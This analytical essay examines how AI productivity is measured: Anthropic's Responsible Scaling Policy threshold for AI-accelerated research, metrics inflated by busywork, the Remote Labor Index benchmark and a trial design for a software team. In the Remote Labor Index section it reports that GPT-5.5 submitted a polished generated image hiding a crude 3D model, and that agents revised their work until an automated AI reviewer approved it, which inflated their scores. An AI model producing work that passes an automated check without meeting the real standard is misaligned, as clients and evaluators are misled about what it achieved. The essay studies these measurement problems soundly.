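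Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses this threshold if capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is plausibly the cause.

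The available figures fall on both sides of two:

| Measure | Increase | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Activity |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | Believed output per person |
| Kwa's estimate from the code count | 2.5 times | Output per researcher |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times | Pace of improvement on benchmarks |
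| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Pace of improvement on benchmarks |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times | Pace of improvement at predicting code |

Only the two index figures come close to measuring what the policy covers, and even they measure progress on benchmarks. The central estimate is 1.9 and the interval includes 2, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how much certainty the policy requires. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it has. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

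The same uncertainty had affected an earlier report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

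A threshold based on the overall pace may also give a late warning. By Greenblatt's formula, the pace doubles only when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's estimate is higher because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power, so algorithmic progress has to become two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup of labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. The required speedup may now be around ten times, because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which is consistent with this, but their earlier reports are a reason not to rely on the agreement.

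A threshold based on researchers' output would give an earlier warning, but it would depend on surveys and counts of code, which are easier to inflate. If Anthropic had applied a limit of two to its staff survey, it would have crossed it by March, when Redwood Research thought the real speedup was nearer 1.5 times. False alarms may also lead people to stop taking the threshold seriously.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that loss, a measure companies can compare, should inform shared safety standards, even though publishing it shows competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

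Such limits would not require anyone to estimate how much of the progress came from agents, which helps when the best evidence on that question is confidential. But a company that reached a limit based only on loss could move its computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its models would keep getting better at research while their loss stayed the same.

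## What makes a measure hard to inflate with busywork

In each of the nine cases so far, a metric could change without any change in the value it was supposed to track. The cases differ in who could change the metric, who bore the consequences, and how people discovered the mismatch.

| What was counted | Who could raise it without adding value | Who bore the hidden cost | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
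| Tokens used | Any employee with pointless jobs to run | The employer, through its AI bill | Staff who talked to reporters |
| Benchmark tests passed | Companies that train models on similar tasks | Whoever has to change the code next | Maintainers who reviewed passing code |
| Lines of code and commits | Anyone whose agent writes at length | People who review, test and release | Releases and app use |
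| Pull requests merged | Developers who merge their own agent's work | Later maintainers | Records of who merged, and later bug fixes |
| Time that developers felt they saved | Hopeful users, without meaning to | The same developers | Random assignment of tasks |
| Hours saved on new tasks | Anyone who takes up work that AI has made cheap | Colleagues who use or maintain the results | A comparison with what people did before |
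| Conversations resolved | Vendors, by redefining a resolution | Customers who phone again or give up | Repeat contacts |
| Hours of office work assisted | Vendors' formulas, and writers of long documents | Readers | A randomised trial and work diaries |
| Manuscripts and merged research code | Authors who split or multiply papers | Referees and people who check proofs | Mathematicians, and tests of the resulting models |

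Only some of this was deliberate. Staff at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce padded their token counts, and a company can stop most of that by dropping the ranking or minimum that prompted it. That wouldn't affect a researcher who sensibly makes more charts because an agent has made them quick to produce.

Much of the extra code on GitHub may have been good, but people still had to review, test and release it. Treating this code as busywork would be a mistake, because more reviewers could turn some of it into finished software. Extra review would not make an unwanted prototype useful.

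Hua's merge data had a different problem. The merge rate was already close to its ceiling, which made it hard to inflate but also of little use for judging a better model. A good measure has to be hard to inflate with busywork and still rise when the work improves.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

The standard economic theory of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which asks why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good, objective measure of output. In its model, a worker (the "agent" of the title) has several tasks, and effort is equally burdensome whichever task it goes into. Paying more for one task therefore draws effort away from the others.

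Suppose a developer can spend an hour either finishing a pull request or reviewing a colleague's code. If the company starts paying £20 for each merged pull request and nothing extra for reviews, each hour of review costs the developer £20. The company then gets more pull requests and less review, even if an hour of review is worth more to it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should pay by results for any other task that competes with it. If the unmeasured task is essential and people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract can be a fixed wage. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her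 classes answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

The theory also includes two remedies besides a fixed wage. An employer can put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and pay by results only in the first. Splitting jobs this way is harder in software, because the same hour of work determines both the quantity and the quality of a developer's code. The employer can also restrict an activity instead of rewarding its alternatives. For example, limiting how many pull requests each developer may have open at once would protect reviewers' time without requiring anyone to measure review quality.

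George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) quantifies the mismatch between a measure and the value it is meant to track. Baker uses one list of weights for how much each of a worker's possible activities adds to value, and another for how much each adds to the measure. If the lists are drawn as arrows, they point the same way when the measure rewards every activity in proportion to its value. The angle between the arrows is the distortion.

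Take a developer who can make useful fixes, worth 1 each, or cosmetic changes, such as renaming a variable, worth 0.1 each. The value weights are (1, 0.1). A company that counts all changes equally uses the weights (1, 1):

*cosine of the angle = (1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ (√(1² + 0.1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 1.1 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.77*

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment. If the company instead counts a cosmetic change as 0.2 of a fix, the cosine rises to 0.995, even though 0.2 is still twice the true value, so the weights only have to be roughly right. Doubling every bonus doesn't change the cosine, because it makes the arrow longer without turning it.

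In a simple version of the model without risk, each further change of the same kind takes the worker more effort than the last, and the employer sets the best bonus it can for the measure it has. The employer's gain, as a share of what a perfect measure would bring, is then the square of the cosine. The last column below extends the example to a developer whose agent cuts the effort needed for any number of cosmetic changes to a tenth but leaves useful fixes as hard as before.

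| Weights in the measure | Angle | Share of the possible gain | Share with cheap cosmetic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1) | 39° | 60% | 33% |
| Close to value (1, 0.2) | 6° | 99% | 94% |

When every change counts equally, the developer who used to make one cosmetic change for every useful fix now makes ten cosmetic changes per fix. So a crude count that was tolerable when people typed every change can become a bad measure after a company adopts agents, even if nobody becomes less honest.

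The better weights require someone to decide which changes are cosmetic, and a developer can describe a renamed variable as a fix. Baker also describes a tradeoff between distortion and risk. Rewarding developers for company profit encourages nearly the right work, but profit depends on so much else that one developer's effect on it is hard to detect. Pull requests are easy to count exactly, but rewarding them encourages the wrong work.

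### Withholding the agent

A company can estimate what would have happened without an agent by randomly choosing which tasks, customers or weeks get it, then comparing them with the rest. The comparison cancels out hiring, reorganisation and anything else that affects both groups alike.

Randomising an experiment does not fix a bad outcome measure. If Fang and colleagues had counted marketing messages instead of sales, their randomised experiment would have shown a very large gain even where sales barely rose.

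The main drawback of random withholding is that people work more slowly without the agent. Some developers would not accept this, so METR's second timed trial lost both participants and tasks. Participants can also secretly use AI when it is withheld. Withholding only the strongest model is easier to enforce, but it measures only the difference between that model and the one used in its place.

When the task list is set before work begins, as in METR's first trial, splitting pull requests or adding unwanted extras doesn't improve the measured result. Listing the tasks takes little time, but the list leaves out valuable new work, and whoever writes it can fill it with tasks that suit AI.

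If the team also estimates each task, the estimates can affect how long the work takes. Shore plots tasks from a release of the video game Star Citizen, whose makers published their internal estimates. Roughly one task in six took exactly as long as planned, which Shore reads as a classic sign of work expanding to fill the time allowed. An agent could halve the effort on such a task without changing the recorded time.

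A company whose staff already use an agent can remove it for a few weeks and see what gets worse. This tests the value of the whole way of working, including tasks that people took up only because of AI. For example, if a weekly dashboard stops and nobody notices, producing it was probably busywork.

Actually taking the agent away is harder to fake than an answer to METR's survey question about giving up salary, but the results are still easy to misread. People can put work off until the agent returns, which hides the loss if the company counts again a month later. They may also have forgotten how to do the job by hand, so the test measures dependence as well as benefit. The company also has to choose a measure that would reflect the loss, since a merge rate like the one in Hua's study may hardly change no matter what developers miss about the agent.

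### Letting the person who pays decide

Busywork gets through most easily when the person who accepts it doesn't have to deal with the consequences. For example, a developer can merge their own agent's code and leave a colleague to untangle it later. One remedy is to let the colleague decide whether the work was worth the time it took them. The reader of a report or the customer who asked for help could answer the same question.

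However, people who get extra work from an agent's output but little benefit may reject too much of it. A volunteer maintainer gains little from a feature that thousands of strangers would enjoy, and some reviewers dislike AI. Reviewers with too much to read may also approve work they have barely looked at. A team that asks for these judgements should limit how many it requests, since it is trying to protect reviewers' time.

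Hiding who did the work reduces reviewers' prejudice, and mixing in human work shows how strict the reviewers are. METR's study with maintainers did both. This design needs paid experts and comparable human work. It can fail if reviewers recognise an agent's style, or if a vendor learns to polish what a reviewer sees in the first ten minutes.

### Paid work as the standard: the Remote Labor Index

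*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to judge agents by whether a client would accept their work. The benchmark comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers on the website Upwork had already completed and agreed to sell as samples. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis.

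The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633. All 240 together represent more than 6,000 hours of work.

Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. They rate it as worse than the freelancer's and unacceptable, as good as the freelancer's, or better. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is rated at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

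An agent can't raise its score on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* by producing more files or choosing easier projects, because the list of projects is fixed and 230 of the 240 are private. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. *RLI* reports that about 46% of failed projects had amateurish quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed for more than one of these reasons.

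Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the November figures in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, taking them from Anthropic's comparison of the models.

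Better models probably explain most of the rise, but the July tests also used a more generous set-up. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent got up to 24 hours. A separate critic agent also sent work back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the update. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. It would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, still well ahead of the others.

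An automation rate doesn't measure how much money an agent saves. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate how much the total cost of the projects falls if the client uses the agent for those it can complete successfully and a person for the rest. If a person charges $200 for one project and $800 for another, an agent that can do only the smaller one, for $50, has an automation rate of 50% but lowers the total cost from $1,000 to $850, a saving of 15%.

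Even that estimate is too favourable because it leaves out failed attempts. The client doesn't know beforehand which project the agent can do, so it may spend another $50 on the agent for the $800 job and then hire a person anyway. The saving then drops to 10%, before counting the time spent checking both results. If Fable 5 had used the full $150 limit on each of the 240 projects, the 38 acceptable results would have cost about $950 each, more than the average freelancer's price. The real cost was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects would finish within it.

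The human baseline is also weaker than METR's. The freelancer's work counts as acceptable by definition, and the evaluators know which work is the agent's. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first, but nobody has measured how often. If that happened 30% of the time, an agent as good as a typical freelancer would score 70%, and a score of 41.3% would be closer to human performance than it looks.

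Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they could have reached a similar rate by chance because agents failed almost everything at the time. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would have agreed on 95% of it. Agreement will be a much better test of their reliability now that the best model passes four projects in ten.

Manual grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A person who opened the 3D file could see this at once. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails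 because it is bad at operating the software needed to inspect such files. The critic agent may have added to the problem, because the newer models had already revised their work until this AI reviewer approved it.

The benchmark leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client and jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the benchmark to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that agents can do a whole job. Both work for Epoch AI, which has since tested agents on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October completed,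 on average, 65% of what the graders looked for. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

An agent can score 65% on a checklist and still fail to meet the standard, because unfinished work earns credit on a checklist. A client who receives two thirds of a floor plan still has to pay someone to finish it, and that person may prefer to start again.

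### Harm that appears later

Each measure of speed needs a second measure that gets worse when people cut corners. For closed tickets, this could be the number of customers who come back within a week, and for merged pull requests, the number of later bug fixes. Cloudflare used such a pair when it cut the cost of its AI code reviews.

*Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences* (Shore, 2026) recommends the value-add percentage, the share of a team's effort that goes into things customers would willingly pay for. New features count, but fixing bugs, handling incidents and manual testing do not, even when they are necessary. Shore used this measure as a vice-president of engineering and found that managers could collect it by asking each team twice a week what it had worked on and how many people were involved.

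Suppose a team has 40 working days each week and spends 26 on features and 14 on bugs and incidents, a value-add percentage of 65%. An agent makes feature work 25% faster, but the code has more faults, and bugs and incidents now take 20 days. In the remaining 20 days, the team delivers what used to take 25, slightly less than it delivered in the original 26. A measure of coding speed would show a 25% gain, while the value-add percentage would fall to 50%.

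A team can cheat by calling a bug fix a feature. More often, neither measure captures the harm, as when customers give up without complaining. Keeping people unsure which measures will count can discourage them from neglecting any one, though it also makes their pay less predictable. The value-add percentage is also slow to show change. Shore needed three to six months to see a trend and a year to be confident that an improvement would last, but expects serious damage from AI to show up sooner.

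A company can also wait a few months and count only the work that has lasted. This excludes closed tickets that customers soon reopen. Jabarian and Henkel's interview results are much more convincing because they waited a month before counting new employees. For code, lasting is weaker evidence, since cosmetic changes and unused features tend to last too. The right test is whether people still use the work, but that takes time to find out, and after six months the company may already have replaced the model it was testing.

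### A plan for one software team

A team of eight could combine several of these designs without much extra work. The trial below follows Shore's 2026 series, except that step 4 adds the hours of reviewers and repairs:

1. The team writes down two ways of working. Shore expects that for most teams these will be a lot of expensive AI and a sprinkling of cheap AI, since few will want to give it up completely. Everyone practises both.
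2. Before each task, the developer estimates how long it will take without knowing which way they will have to work. People who expect AI to help would otherwise give lower estimates for the tasks that use it.
3. A coin toss decides which way the developer works.
4. The team records the hours spent by everyone, including reviewers and whoever repairs faults within 30 days.
5. The team divides the actual time for each task by its estimate and compares the two groups.

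Developers who always underestimate do no harm, because they underestimate both kinds of task:

*change in time = (typical actual ÷ estimate with heavy AI use) ÷ (typical actual ÷ estimate with light AI use) − 1*

If tasks typically take twice their estimated time with light use and 1.5 times with heavy use, heavy use saves 25% of the time. A few tasks always run far over, so the team should use medians or average the logarithms of the ratios of actual to estimated time.

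Mixing the two kinds of task in the same weeks also matters. Shore notes that companies introducing AI often also simplify their request process and bring business experts closer to developers. Those changes speed up any team, so they should apply to both ways of working.

Alongside the trial, the manager tracks the value-add percentage every month. Shore also watches the heaviest token users, because a rise among light users may only mean that they are learning the tools. A sudden rise among the heaviest users could mean that the code has become harder to change, or that someone has found a good use for an agent, so it is only a reason to ask why. None of these figures should go into performance reviews.

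### How small an effect the team could detect

METR's second timed trial included 47 new recruits and still had an interval of about ±12 percentage points around its estimate of a 4% saving. Intervals narrow with the square root of the amount of data, so a single team will do worse. The trial averaged about 14 tasks per developer. If eight people do the same number each, the interval is roughly:

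*±12 × √(47 ÷ 8) ≈ ±29 points*

At three randomised tasks per person per week, those 14 tasks would take about five weeks. Carrying on for longer helps only slowly:

| Trial | Approximate interval |
|---|---|
| Eight developers for five weeks | ±29 points |
| Eight developers for six months | ±12 points |
| Eight developers for three years | ±5 points |

These figures assume that the team's tasks vary as much as METR's did. Even after three years, the team would fail to detect a real saving of 5% about half the time, and by then the trial would have covered several generations of models. A company could get the same precision in five weeks by pooling data from 34 such teams.

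A small effect can still be worth having. If a developer costs £10,000 a month and the tools cost £200, a 2% gain in the value of the developer's work pays for the tools, but no team will ever detect a gain that small. The company may as well keep the tools and watch the value-add percentage for signs of harm, without claiming to know the size of the benefit.

Heavy spending is easier to test because only a large effect would justify it. The heaviest users in the organisation Shore describes spent $21,000 a month each on tokens. If such a developer costs $15,000 a month, the tokens raise the total cost to 2.4 times what it was, so the developer has to become about 2.4 times as productive to justify them. On work of equal value, that means cutting the time per task by 58%. A five-week test with eight people could detect a saving that large, and a company that has seen no sign of one by then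 has good reason to cut the budget.
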